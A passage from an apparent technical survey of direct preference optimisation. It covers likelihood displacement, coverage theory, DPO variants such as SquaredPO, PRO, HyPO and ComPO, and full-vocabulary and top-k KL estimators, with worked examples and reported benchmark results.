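Any policy therefore has an implicit reward, the one for which it would be optimal. DPO trains the policy so that its implicit reward fits people's comparisons, using the same loss as for a reward model. Only the difference between the two rewards enters, so Z(x) cancels, which leaves

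L_DPO = −log σ(u)

u = β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)]

The gradient is

∇L_DPO = −β σ(−u) [∇log π(y_w|x) − ∇log π(y_l|x)]

The factor σ(−u) is one half at the start and shrinks towards zero as the preferred response pulls ahead.

DPO replaces the reward model and the sampling with a single supervised loss. It is equivalent to RLHF only if its implicit reward is accurate for every individual response. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, call this condition unrealistic, because supervised learning can at best make the reward accurate on average over responses like those in the data. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, add that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the optimal solution, not while training is still approaching it.

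### Both responses can become less probable

The loss depends only on u, the difference between two log-ratios. If both responses become a hundred times less probable, u and the loss stay the same. *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) calls this likelihood underdetermination.

Suppose "Name a fruit" has three possible answers, the dataset prefers "Apple" to "Potato", and "Pear" is unseen. With β at 0.1, two very different policies have the same loss:

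| | Apple | Potato | Pear | DPO loss | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Apple policy | 0.90 | 9 × 10^−23 | 0.10 | 0.006 | 0.62 |
| Pear policy | 0.01 | 10^−24 | 0.99 | 0.006 | 2.23 |

The pear policy almost never gives the preferred answer, yet its loss is close to zero. An explicit KL penalty would favour the apple policy unless "Pear" had a higher reward. The loss would be the same if "Pear" were a harmful answer.

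Guo and colleagues suggest that training drifts in this direction because, after supervised fine-tuning, the responses in a pair are far more probable than meaningless text, and forgetting tends to lower the probabilities of both responses. Once u is large, the gradient is almost zero, so nothing raises them again. IPO, a variant of DPO, aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever larger one, but its loss still depends only on the difference.

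Real responses also hold far less probability than "Apple" does here. In one pair from *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned the two responses log-probabilities of −46.8 and −47.4, which together make up less than 10^−20 of the total probability. Nearly all the probability is on unseen responses before training starts, so the main concern is how training redistributes it among them.

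### Which tokens gain

The squeezing effect accounts for some of this redistribution, but likelihood displacement also occurs where squeezing cannot explain it. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied one prompt with two single-token responses. If the logits were free parameters, each DPO step would raise the preferred token's logit, lower the rejected token's by the same amount and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred token would always become more probable.

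In practice it became less probable in all their runs. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements with which the model agrees or disagrees in one token. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the preferred tokens and then trained each with DPO on a single random prompt. The probabilities below are averages over ten prompts, before training and at the point of the largest fall:

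| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred token | Gaining tokens with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

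When the two tokens had opposite meanings, variants of the preferred word gained probability, such as "yes" without a capital. Razin and colleagues call this benign displacement. When the tokens had similar meanings, some of the largest gains went to words that meant the opposite, which they call catastrophic displacement. They found similar results when they skipped the initial fine-tuning and when they used IPO.

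The explanation lies in the hidden state that all the logits share. The gradient of the log-ratio between the two tokens with respect to the hidden state is w_+ − w_−, the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. For a small step, the log-probability of any token z changes in proportion to

w_z · (w_+ − w_−) − Σ_v p_v w_v · (w_+ − w_−)

The last term is the same for every token, so the tokens that gain most are those whose vectors point along w_+ − w_−. Subtracting two similar vectors removes what they have in common, which for "No" and "Never" is their negative meaning.

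Suppose the vectors have one coordinate for negation and one for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). The difference "No" minus "Never" is (−0.5, −1), which points away from negation. If the starting probabilities are 0.85, 0.01 and 0.14, then per unit of step size the log-probabilities change by −0.13 for "No", −1.38 for "Never" and +0.87 for "Yes". The preferred token, "No", has gained relative to the rejected token, "Never", as the loss requires, but both have lost probability to "Yes".

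The same step also changes the output vectors, which raises the preferred token's probability, so that probability falls only if the effect through the hidden state is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that it tends to fall more when w_+ · w_− is large, or when other probable tokens align with w_+ − w_−. The proof uses infinitely small steps and treats the hidden states as free parameters, so it describes the direction of the pressure on this probability better than its size in a full network.

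### A score that predicts displacement

For longer responses, the hidden states at every position matter as well. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden states over all positions of the preferred response, and H_l the same sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. Computing it takes one pass over the dataset and no training.

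They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, by this score and trained on subsets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The log-probability of the preferred responses fell more at higher scores in every model, and it rose at the lowest scores. Edit distance between the responses and the similarity of their last hidden states did not predict displacement. The score partly reflects length, because hidden states tend to have positive inner products and a longer rejected response adds more of these products to the score.

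In another experiment, displacement undid the behaviour that training was meant to reinforce. Razin and colleagues took two models that already refused most unsafe requests and trained them to refuse more. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt from SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal or not. Refusals were preferred over other answers, and a reward model chose between answers with the same label. In more than 70% of pairs, both answers were refusals.

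DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability from refusals in general to compliance. Razin and colleagues saw the same drop when they trained separately on pairs of non-refusals.

The models generated the responses themselves, so a mismatch between the data and the policy cannot be the cause. The training also included no reward for helpfulness that might have competed with refusing. But both models were small, and the dataset consisted mainly of pairs that are dangerous according to the theory. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO improves models. They also find it difficult to describe in general which long responses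 gain probability.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates dropped again beyond that. The filter removes one cause of displacement but does not constrain unseen responses.

### What offline training needs from the data

Razin and colleagues explain how displacement happens during training. Song and colleagues ask what a preference dataset would have to contain to rule it out. They use the idea of coverage, which compares the probability a policy gives to a response with the probability that the data source gives it. If the reference model generated the data, global coverage requires a constant C such that

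π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ≤ C

for every policy π, every prompt and every response.

They prove that DPO can fail completely without this condition. Suppose the reference model produces only "Apple" and "Potato", never "Pear", and DPO's implicit reward for each of the two is too low by 0.01. With β at 0.1, each probability is e^(−0.1) times its optimal value. The remaining 9.5% must go to "Pear", the only other response. Since the reference model gives "Pear" zero probability, the reverse KL is infinite even though the reward error on the data is tiny.

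A softmax never returns exactly zero, so the KL would be finite in practice, but it could still be large. If the reference model gave "Pear" a probability of 10^−30, giving it 9.5% would add more than 6 nats to the KL. The DPO loss permits such a policy, but the result doesn't show that gradient descent will find it.

Online RLHF avoids this failure by penalising the policy's own samples. If the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the trained policy must do at least as well on the penalised objective as the reference model, whose KL is zero. It can gain at most 2R in reward, so

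KL(π, π_ref) ≤ 2R/β

RLHF needs the data to cover only policies within the KL limit, a condition Song and colleagues call local coverage, whereas DPO needs it to cover all policies. For both methods, the policy's shortfall from the optimum is at most on the order of C√ε, where ε is the mean squared reward error on the data and C is the coverage constant for the policies that must be covered.

Neither guarantee is strong for language models, although the separation is clear in theory. A policy may put all its probability on a single response, so the global constant is at least one divided by the reference model's smallest response probability. For 24-token continuations with GPT-2's vocabulary, this bound is more than 10^112. The local constant is smaller but can also be huge. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the KL limit is 20 nats, which lets a policy give half its probability to a response that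 the reference model gave about 10^−18.

A fall in the probability of both seen responses can also be a good sign. Song and colleagues give three responses the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and each response's logit is a weighted sum of its features. All three start with equal probability. If the dataset contains only the first two and people prefer the second, DPO lowers the first feature's weight and raises the second's. Changing each weight by one gives probabilities of 9%, 24% and 67%. Both seen responses have lost probability to the third, which is the right result if people would like the third even more than the second. Whether displacement helps therefore depends on how well the network's features match what people value, and the offline loss doesn't test this on the responses that gain probability.

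### Holding up the preferred response

The simplest remedy adds the log-probability of the preferred response to the loss:

L = L_DPO − λ log π(y_w|x)

The gradient of this term does not vanish when u is large. Before it is multiplied by λ, the added term is 0.11 for the apple policy and 4.6 for the pear policy, so the two losses now differ. In the refusal experiment, adding the term prevented the fall in refusal rates, though filtering the data raised them more.

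The term constrains unseen responses only by leaving them less probability. That works for the one-word response "Apple", but a long preferred response with probability e^−47 could become a billion times more probable and still leave nearly all the probability to unseen responses. The network may generalise from the preferred response to similar ones, which probably explains much of the benefit. Guo and colleagues object that extra supervised terms can undermine the purpose of preference training, because they make the policy imitate a response that was only the better of two.

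### Replacing the KL divergence

A different approach changes the divergence from which DPO derives its loss. An f-divergence has the form

D_f(π, π_ref) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) f(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

For reverse KL, f(t) = t log t, where t is the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Repeating the DPO derivation with another suitable f gives

L_f = −log σ(β f′(t_w) − β f′(t_l))

where t_w and t_l are the ratios for the preferred and rejected responses and f′ is the derivative of f.

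*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for this whole family, the loss is the same if the penalty sums over only the seen responses and leaves the others unpenalised. Changing f therefore cannot, by itself, penalise unseen responses.

The choice of penalty function f can change what happens to the seen responses. The KL penalty uses f(t) = t log t, where t is the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its reference probability. This function is lowest at t = 0.37, where it is negative. If the penalty covers only seen responses, the objective improves when the policy lowers them to that ratio and moves the probability to unseen responses, which incur no penalty. Pipano and colleagues prove that every optimum of this restricted problem gives each seen response at most 37% of its reference probability,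 provided some unseen response has at least as high a reward. They call f displacement-resistant if its minimum lies at t = 1 or above. The derivation of the loss also requires f′(t) to fall to minus infinity as t approaches zero, so that the optimal policy never gives a response zero probability.

#### SquaredPO

Pipano and colleagues presented SquaredPO, a loss that meets both conditions, at ICLR 2026. It uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has the same form as the k2 estimate, but the average is taken over the reference model's responses. The derivative of f is (log t)/t, so the loss looks like DPO's with β divided by t. The further a preferred response's probability falls, the more strongly the loss counteracts the drop.

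SquaredPO also needs much smaller changes in probability to reach a low loss. If the preferred response stays at its reference probability and β is 0.1, DPO must make the rejected response about 10^22 times less probable to reach a loss of 0.006. SquaredPO reaches that loss when the rejected response falls to 6% of its reference probability. Training can then stop earlier, which leaves less time for displacement. The loss also doesn't reward raising the preferred response beyond 2.7 times its reference probability, where (log t)/t peaks.

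However, the apple and pear policies both have a SquaredPO loss of almost zero, so the loss still allows nearly all the probability to go to an unseen answer. Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. They report less displacement and more resistance to overoptimisation than with DPO, and competitive performance on standard benchmarks.

#### Chi-squared preference optimisation

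Chi-squared preference optimisation addresses a different weakness, which is that a small KL allows very large probability ratios between the policy and the reference. If a policy produces a response 1% of the time, the reference probability of that response can be 60,000 times lower when the reverse KL is at most 0.1, but only about 12 times lower when the chi-squared divergence is at most 0.1.

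A chi-squared penalty alone, with f(t) = (t − 1)²/2, fails the condition on f′ because its derivative is −1 at t = 0. Adding the KL term solves this:

f(t) = t log t + (t − 1)²/2

f′(t) = log t + t

The loss then has log t + t in place of DPO's log t. If a response's implicit reward is 10β higher than that of a response still at its reference probability, its own probability is about 22,000 times its reference value under DPO, but only about nine times under the combined penalty.

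The combined penalty restrains large increases among seen responses, but t becomes negligible beside log t when a response loses probability. The loss is 0.005 for the apple policy and 0.006 for the pear policy, almost the same as under DPO. Since f is smallest at t = 0.57, the combined penalty isn't displacement-resistant by Pipano and colleagues' definition either.

### Extending the penalty beyond the pair

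Guo and colleagues locate the problem in how DPO estimates its loss. With unlimited data, they show, the DPO loss has the same gradient as the sum of two terms:

−β E[s(y) log π(y|x)] + ½ E[KL(B(½), B(σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))]

The first average is over responses from the data source, and s(y) is the probability that people prefer y to another response from that source, minus one half. The second average is over pairs of responses. B(q) is a coin that lands heads with probability q, and r is the implicit reward, so the second average grows whenever the ratio of two responses' probabilities is higher under the policy than under the reference model.

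Only the first term uses people's preferences. The second is a regulariser that could include any response, even an unlabelled one. Ordinary DPO computes it on the labelled pairs alone, which brings back the underdetermination. Guo and colleagues prove that if it covered every response, the ratio of trained to reference probability at the optimum would be the same for all unseen responses, so they would not drift relative to one another. Preferred responses would have a higher ratio and rejected ones a lower ratio.

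Summing over every response is impossible, so their method, PRO, merges all unseen responses into one "hyper response". Its probability is one minus that of the seen responses, which takes almost no computation. For pairwise data, one version of PRO amounts to DPO with an added comparison, labelled as a tie, between each seen response and the hyper response. In the fruit example, "Pear" is the only response in the hyper response. With equal weights, the two ties add 3.20 to the loss of the apple policy and 3.58 to that of the pear policy, so the pear policy now has the higher loss.

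The merger limits only the total probability of unseen responses, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot control them individually. They argue that a fixed total stops any one of them from growing indefinitely, and that most start with very low probabilities. But a fixed total gives weak protection when responses are long. If the seen pair holds 10^−20 of the probability, the total for unseen responses stays practically one however the policy changes, and a harmful response could take most of it. In that case, PRO mainly fixes the absolute probabilities of the seen responses.

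This still helped in training. With Pythia-6.9B on Anthropic's dialogue preferences and β at 0.1, DPO's responses grew much longer and its win rate fell during training, while PRO's length and win rate stayed steady. Guo and colleagues then trained a Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback and compared each method at its best β:

| | DPO | PRO, pairwise version |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate | 18.4% | 20.2% |
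| AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | 19.8% | 19.6% |
| MT-Bench, out of 10 | 5.52 | 6.06 |
| IFEval, following precise instructions | 19.2% | 29.0% |

With 99% of the responses labelled as good removed, the single-label version produced repetitive, meaningless text and won only 6% of comparisons. Raising β did not fix this, but multiplying the regulariser's weight by seven raised the win rate to 57%.

### Adding a KL at each prefix

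*Token-level* methods extend the penalty to unsampled tokens at the prefixes in the dataset. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives some reason to do this. In Mistral-7B models trained with DPO, a small share of tokens had very different probabilities from those in the reference model. With a smaller β, that share grew, the probability of the end-of-response token changed more, and the models generally wrote longer answers. The paper concludes that a sequence-level constraint does not prevent extreme differences between tokens. But these runs had only DPO's implicit constraint, so they are weaker evidence about an explicit sequence-level KL penalty.

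Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, add up the full-vocabulary forward KL at every prefix of a response:

D(y) = Σ_t KL(π_ref(·|x, y_<t), π(·|x, y_<t))

Under DPO on film reviews, D grew much faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. The first version of their loss includes the difference:

L = −log σ(u − β[D(y_l) − D(y_w)])

The method needs no sampling, because both networks already compute every logit at these prefixes. The calculation now includes "pear" at the prefix "Name a fruit", although no response in the dataset contains it.

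Because the two KL terms have opposite signs, the loss falls when D shrinks along the rejected response, but also when D grows along the preferred one, so it encourages the policy to move away from the reference model there. The terms also cancel at every prefix the two responses share, which always includes the prompt. For single-token responses such as "No" and "Never", the prompt is the only prefix, so the new term vanishes and the loss is exactly DPO's.

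After analysing the gradient of the loss, Zeng and colleagues modify it in a second version. In sentiment control and single-turn dialogue, they report a better balance than DPO between following preferences and keeping outputs diverse. In *TokenRatio*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) criticise existing token-level methods for splitting a preference between whole responses into steps, which leaves the best choice at each prefix implicit. They instead model preferences between next tokens directly, and report higher output diversity than with either kind of method.

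This type of penalty restrains an unseen response only at the token where it diverges from a response in the dataset, because training never visits the prefixes after that token.

### Sampling without labels

Song and colleagues restore the missing part of the objective by sampling from the policy again. Their method, HyPO, maximises

log σ(u) − λ KL(π, π_ref)

The method computes the first term on the labelled pairs, as DPO does. For the second term, it samples responses from the policy to prompts in the dataset and penalises each according to its log-ratio, using the sequence-level reverse-KL gradient. These sampled responses need no labels or reward model.

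HyPO therefore acts directly on unseen responses. The more probability an unseen response gains, the more often the program samples it. The pear policy would answer "Pear" in 99% of samples, each with a log-ratio of 2.3, and the penalty would make that answer less probable.

Song and colleagues compared HyPO with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as judge. The results are averages over three runs:

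| Model | Method | Win rate | Reverse KL, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO also kept the KL on validation prompts lower than DPO did when training ran for five epochs instead of one. In a chat experiment that trained only the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, HyPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 30.7% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 28.4% for DPO. DPO lowered the model's MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO lowered it only to 8.09.

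The reduction in KL is the most direct evidence for any of these remedies, because KL is measured on the policy's own responses. But 49 nats is still large, and PPO with a reward model achieved higher win rates on the same summarisation task. HyPO penalises a good unseen response as heavily as a bad one with the same log-ratio, since only the labelled pairs show which responses are better. It is also slower than DPO because it has to generate text during training, which Guo and colleagues estimate takes 10 to 100 times as long as training on that text.

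Chen and colleagues use policy samples more sparingly. Their method, ComPO, starts from pairs whose two responses have similar probabilities under the reference model, and does not use the DPO gradient on them. It makes many small random changes to the output layer and counts each as a success only if the preferred response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. It then combines the results into a single update. Because a change that makes both responses less probable never counts as a success, the method directly opposes displacement of the seen pair.

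The online extension adds a limit on the reverse KL. In its basic form, the program calculates each proposed policy's KL and rejects the update if it exceeds a threshold τ. Chen and colleagues prove that such a policy needs coverage only within that KL limit, as in Song and colleagues' result.

An exact sequence-level KL is infeasible, so the practical version uses a substitute. It samples responses from the current policy, divides each log-ratio by the response's length and averages the results to get d. The step size is then

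γ_t = γ / (1 + ρ max(d − τ_p, 0))

with γ, ρ and τ_p as fixed settings. These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.3% | 11.7% | 38.3% |
| DPO, then offline ComPO | 16.2% | 12.4% | 40.0% |
| With smaller steps at high d | 17.4% | 12.7% | 42.1% |
| Also reusing successful batches | 18.6% | 13.1% | 42.6% |

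The gains are consistent but mostly small, and win rates do not show whether the policy stayed closer to the reference model. Chen and colleagues state that the practical version of ComPO does not enforce the KL limit and that their theorem does not apply to it. HyPO makes a sampled response with a high log-ratio less probable, whereas practical ComPO only takes a shorter next step. The direction of that step still comes from the labelled pairs, so an unseen response that has already gained probability can keep that gain.

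## Computing the penalty over more of the vocabulary

HyPO reaches unseen responses by sampling from the policy, but it still computes the penalty at each prefix from one token. The most direct way to include the unsampled tokens is to use the probabilities that both networks have already computed for them. The program replaces the sampled token's log-ratio with K(c), the KL summed over the full vocabulary, at every prefix c of the response.

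Rare tokens benefit most from this change. In the five-token example, the expected gradient on the logit of token 5 is −0.017. With k1 in the reward, 94% of that gradient comes from the 1% of visits on which the program samples token 5. On the other visits, the gradient is smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, and its sign depends on which token the program sampled. The full sum gives −0.017 on every visit. Most prefixes are visited only once, so without the full sum, a rare token would usually get almost no correction.

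### The same average with less noise

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, derive the full sum from a standard result in statistics, the Rao–Blackwell theorem. If we replace an estimate with its average given part of the data, its expected value stays the same and its variance cannot rise. Here the known part is the prefix, and the average runs over the next token. The variance of k1 at one position splits into two parts:

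Var(k1) = Var(K(c)) + E[Var(k1 | c)]

The full sum removes the second part, the noise from drawing a single token. At the prefix in the five-token example, the standard deviation falls from 0.35 to zero. The full sum also can't be negative, whereas k1 often is.

Amini and colleagues state the same result for the total over a whole response, but with a further condition, because the noise at different positions can cancel. Suppose the policy starts a response with "a" or "b", each with probability 0.5, while the reference model gives them 0.9 and 0.1. After "a", the policy always writes "c", to which the reference model gives 1/9. After "b", both models always write "c". The policy gives each complete response a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives each 0.1, so k1 always adds up to log 5, or 1.61. The full sums add up to 2.71 for the response starting with "a" and 0.51 for the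 one starting with "b". Their average is also 1.61, but they vary between responses while k1 is constant. Such exact cancellation is probably rare in language models.

The gradient needs some care too, because differentiating the full sum leaves out how the policy's choices affect which prefixes it reaches. For the sequence-level gradient, Amini and colleagues use

∇ sequence-level KL = E[Σ_t (∇K_t + K_t ∇log π(y_<t|x))]

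where K_t is the full sum at position t. The first term contains every token in the vocabulary. The second still depends on the sampled tokens, so part of the noise remains.

### Measurements on film reviews

Amini and colleagues used DPO to make a GPT-2 model write more positive film reviews, then estimated its KL from the original model. They took 512 prompts and sampled 4,000 responses to each. The table gives the average over prompts when each estimate uses one response per prompt:

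| Estimate | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| k3 on the whole response | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Full vocabulary at each prefix | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The full sum cut the variance roughly in half, so k1 would need about twice as many responses for the same precision. The remaining variance comes from which prefixes the policy sampled. k3 did badly because a few responses had become far less probable under the policy than under the original model, which made the ratio π_ref/π enormous. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low mean to numerical errors in computing that ratio.

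They then used k1 and the full sum in RLHF with the same kind of model. A sentiment classifier supplied the reward, so the set-up is closer to preference training than the mathematics experiments are, although it involved no human judgements. Over five runs with each estimate, the k1 runs varied widely in reward and KL, while the full-sum runs consistently combined high reward with a reasonable KL.

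A larger comparison included 18 models trained with each estimate, using values of β from 0.01 to 0.1. A model was on the Pareto front if no other model had both a higher reward and a lower KL. The full sum produced 76% of the models on the front, and 95% of those with a KL below 5. This is good evidence that a less noisy penalty gives a better trade-off between reward and KL. It is weaker evidence about individual rare tokens, because they hardly affect the total KL.

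### Memory and speed

Summing over the full vocabulary adds little arithmetic. In a model whose hidden state has 4,096 numbers, computing one logit takes 4,096 multiplications, and adding that token to the KL takes only a few more operations. Amini and colleagues conclude that the full sum does not change the order of the running time.

Memory is the larger problem. According to Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, current vocabularies typically contain 130,000 to 260,000 tokens. With a vocabulary of 150,000 and a response of 10,000 tokens, each network returns 1.5 billion logits. The table assumes four bytes per number and counts only the log-probabilities or logits:

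| What the program keeps | One response, one model | 16 responses, two models |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled token only | 40 kB | 1.3 MB |
| 32 tokens per prefix | 1.3 MB | 41 MB |
| Full vocabulary | 6 GB | 192 GB |

Keeping 32 tokens also requires storing their IDs, which roughly doubles the storage for each response, but the saving is still more than a thousandfold.

A program can avoid storing the full table by computing it in pieces. The logits at a position depend only on the hidden state and the output vectors, so the program can store the 4,096 numbers in each position's hidden state and recompute the 150,000 logits as needed. At two bytes per number, the hidden states for the whole response take 82 MB. If the program handles 500 positions at a time, the logits take 300 MB per model. This method requires running the output layer more than once.

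Restricting the sum to the most probable tokens saves memory but not necessarily time. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this restriction in *JuDi* for speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. Their program accepts a drafted token if the KL between the two models' next-token distributions is below a threshold. Computing the KL on the top 20 or top 200 tokens was no faster than using the full vocabulary, because finding those tokens and collecting their scores from scattered memory locations used up the time saved on the sum.

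Sun and colleagues had not written optimised GPU code for either calculation, so their result doesn't show which would be faster if both were optimised. Decoding also needs no gradients, so the memory saving matters less there than in training. At the strictest threshold they compared, truncation lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 87.5% to 86.0% with 20 tokens and to 86.4% with 200. At the three looser thresholds, the truncated versions did as well as the full sum or slightly better.

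### Dropping or merging the tail

A top-k KL computes the exact terms for the k most probable tokens. Programs differ in how they treat the remaining tokens, called the tail. In the five-token example with k = 2, the policy gives the tail a total probability of 0.15, while the reference model gives it 0.30.

The simplest version drops the tail and keeps

Σ_(v in top k) p_v log(p_v/q_v)

This comes to 0.173, more than twice the true KL of 0.079, because the omitted terms were all negative. The gradient is a more serious problem because, even when the policy equals the reference model, the sum can fall if probability moves from the top tokens to the tail. For a fixed set of top tokens, the sum is lowest when each has 37% of its reference probability. Pipano and colleagues found the same figure for a penalty that covers only the seen responses. In training, the program reselects the top tokens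 at each step, so a tail token enters the sum if its probability grows enough.

Dropping the tail from the forward KL has the opposite effect. The remaining sum decreases as the policy puts more probability on the reference model's top tokens, and it has no terms for the others, so it is minimised when the tail has zero probability. If the top 32 tokens hold 99% of the reference probability, each of them ends up about 1% above its reference value at the minimum.

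Another version merges the tail into a single category. Let P and Q be the tail's total probabilities under the policy and the reference model. The program adds

P log(P/Q)

to the exact terms. The result is a true KL between two coarser distributions, so it is never negative and is zero when the policy equals the reference model.

Merging loses all information about how the tail's probability is divided. To find the size of this loss, write each tail token's probability as p_v = P p′_v and q_v = Q q′_v, where p′ and q′ are the distributions within the tail. Since p′ sums to one,

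Σ_tail p_v log(p_v/q_v) = P log(P/Q) + P Σ_tail p′_v log(p′_v/q′_v)

The merged version keeps the first term on the right and omits the second, which is the tail's probability times the KL inside the tail. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) gives this identity for a KL between an older and a newer copy of the policy. In the five-token example, the merged KL is 0.0686 and the omitted term is 0.15 × 0.0712, or 0.0107, which add up to the full KL of 0.0793.

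The merged KL omits drift among unsampled tokens in the tail, which this penalty was supposed to catch. The policy could swap the probabilities of a harmless tail token and a harmful one without changing the merged KL. If the program selects the policy's own top k tokens, no tail token can be more probable than any of them, so its probability is at most 1/(k + 1), or about 3% with k = 32. A token whose probability rises above that must be among the top k, where its contribution to the KL is computed exactly.

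The most extreme merger treats the sampled token as one category and all other tokens as the second. This binary KL is

p_u log(p_u/q_u) + (1 − p_u) log[(1 − p_u)/(1 − q_u)]

for a sampled token u. It needs nothing beyond the two probabilities the program already has. Averaged over the policy's samples in the five-token example, it is 0.029, little more than a third of the KL.

The table compares the gradients on the five logits when the program differentiates each version. The binary column is an average over samples. Gradient descent raises logits with negative gradients.

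| Token | Policy | Reference | Full sum | Tail dropped | Tail merged | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.131 | 0.091 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.020 | −0.006 | −0.017 | −0.053 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.048 | −0.102 | −0.076 | −0.026 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | −0.040 | −0.041 | −0.030 | −0.010 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.017 | −0.010 | −0.008 | −0.002 |

Dropping the tail and merging it both raise the logits of tokens 3, 4 and 5 in proportion to their current probabilities, regardless of their probabilities under the reference model. Token 5, which has lost the largest share of its probability, therefore receives about half the upward push it should. The binary KL gives it about a seventh of the push it should receive, and gives the largest upward push to token 2, which is already at its reference probability.

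### Sampling one token from the tail

Zhang and Ba keep the full KL in expectation by drawing one additional token from the tail at each prefix. The policy doesn't continue the response from this token and uses it only for the penalty. When the samples come from the current policy, their algorithm for the reverse KL is, in simplified form:

```
S       = top_k(p)                        # most probable tokens
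head    = sum(p[S] * log(p[S] / q[S]))    # exact part

z       = sample(p outside S)             # one tail token
weight  = stop_gradient(sum(p outside S))
ratio   = p[z] / stop_gradient(p[z])      # always 1
tail    = weight * ratio * stop_gradient(log(p[z] / q[z]))

delta   = sum(p[S] - stop_gradient(p[S])) # always 0
penalty = head - delta + tail
```

The weight corrects for sampling only from the tail. In the five-token example, the program draws token 3, 4 or 5 with probabilities of 67%, 27% and 7%, then multiplies the log-ratio by the weight, 0.15. The resulting penalties are 0.112, 0.035 and −0.069, which average 0.079. Their standard deviation is 0.05, compared with 0.35 for k1. Matching this precision with k1 would take about 44 draws at this prefix.

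`ratio` equals 1, but its gradient is ∇log p(z). Multiplying `ratio` by the fixed log-ratio gives the same gradient as k1 in the reward.

`delta` equals zero and is also there to correct the gradient. Differentiating a term of the exact sum gives ∇p_v [log(p_v/q_v) + 1], and the "+ 1" parts cancel over the whole vocabulary. The sampled tail term has no "+ 1" part, so those of the top tokens do not cancel. They add up to the gradient of the top tokens' total probability, and minimising that probability would move probability into the tail even if the policy equalled the reference model. In the five-token example, the error on token 1's logit would be 0.09, compared with a correct gradient of 0.125. Subtracting `delta` removes this error.

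Zhang and Ba prove that, with the correction, both the value and the gradient are right on average for any k. The method becomes a one-sample estimate at k = 0 and the full sum when k equals the vocabulary size. They use a similar algorithm for the forward KL, but select the top tokens from the reference model. This choice matters for preserving alternatives because a token the policy has nearly dropped can still be among the reference model's top 32.

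The additional draw includes rare tokens in the penalty much more often. In the earlier example, where two tokens swapped probabilities of 0.0019 and 0.0001, 88% of batches of 64 visits contained neither token. With k = 1, this algorithm draws one of the two on every visit, while merging the tail always hides the swap. But the tail of a real vocabulary contains more than 100,000 tokens, and a token with a ten-thousandth of the tail's probability is drawn only about once in 10,000 draws.

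### Results with top-k penalties

Most tests of these methods are in RLVR. Wang and colleagues use a top-k sum called TIKE in GRPO, with importance weights to correct for samples from an older policy. They report better results and much lower gradient variance than with one-sample estimates, and close agreement with the full sum. They argue that the top tokens suffice because a few tokens hold most of the probability at a typical prefix. This argument is sound for the KL as a whole, but it doesn't establish that the probabilities of tail tokens stay close to the reference model's.

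Zhang and Ba give more detail on which change helped. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to answer questions with a search engine and tested it on seven sets of questions. Their full method, EMA-PG, combines a top-k KL with a reference model that slowly follows the policy. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

| Training | HotpotQA | Average of seven sets |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 29.7 | 31.2 |
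| Moving reference, sampled KL (k3) | 34.5 | 34.8 |
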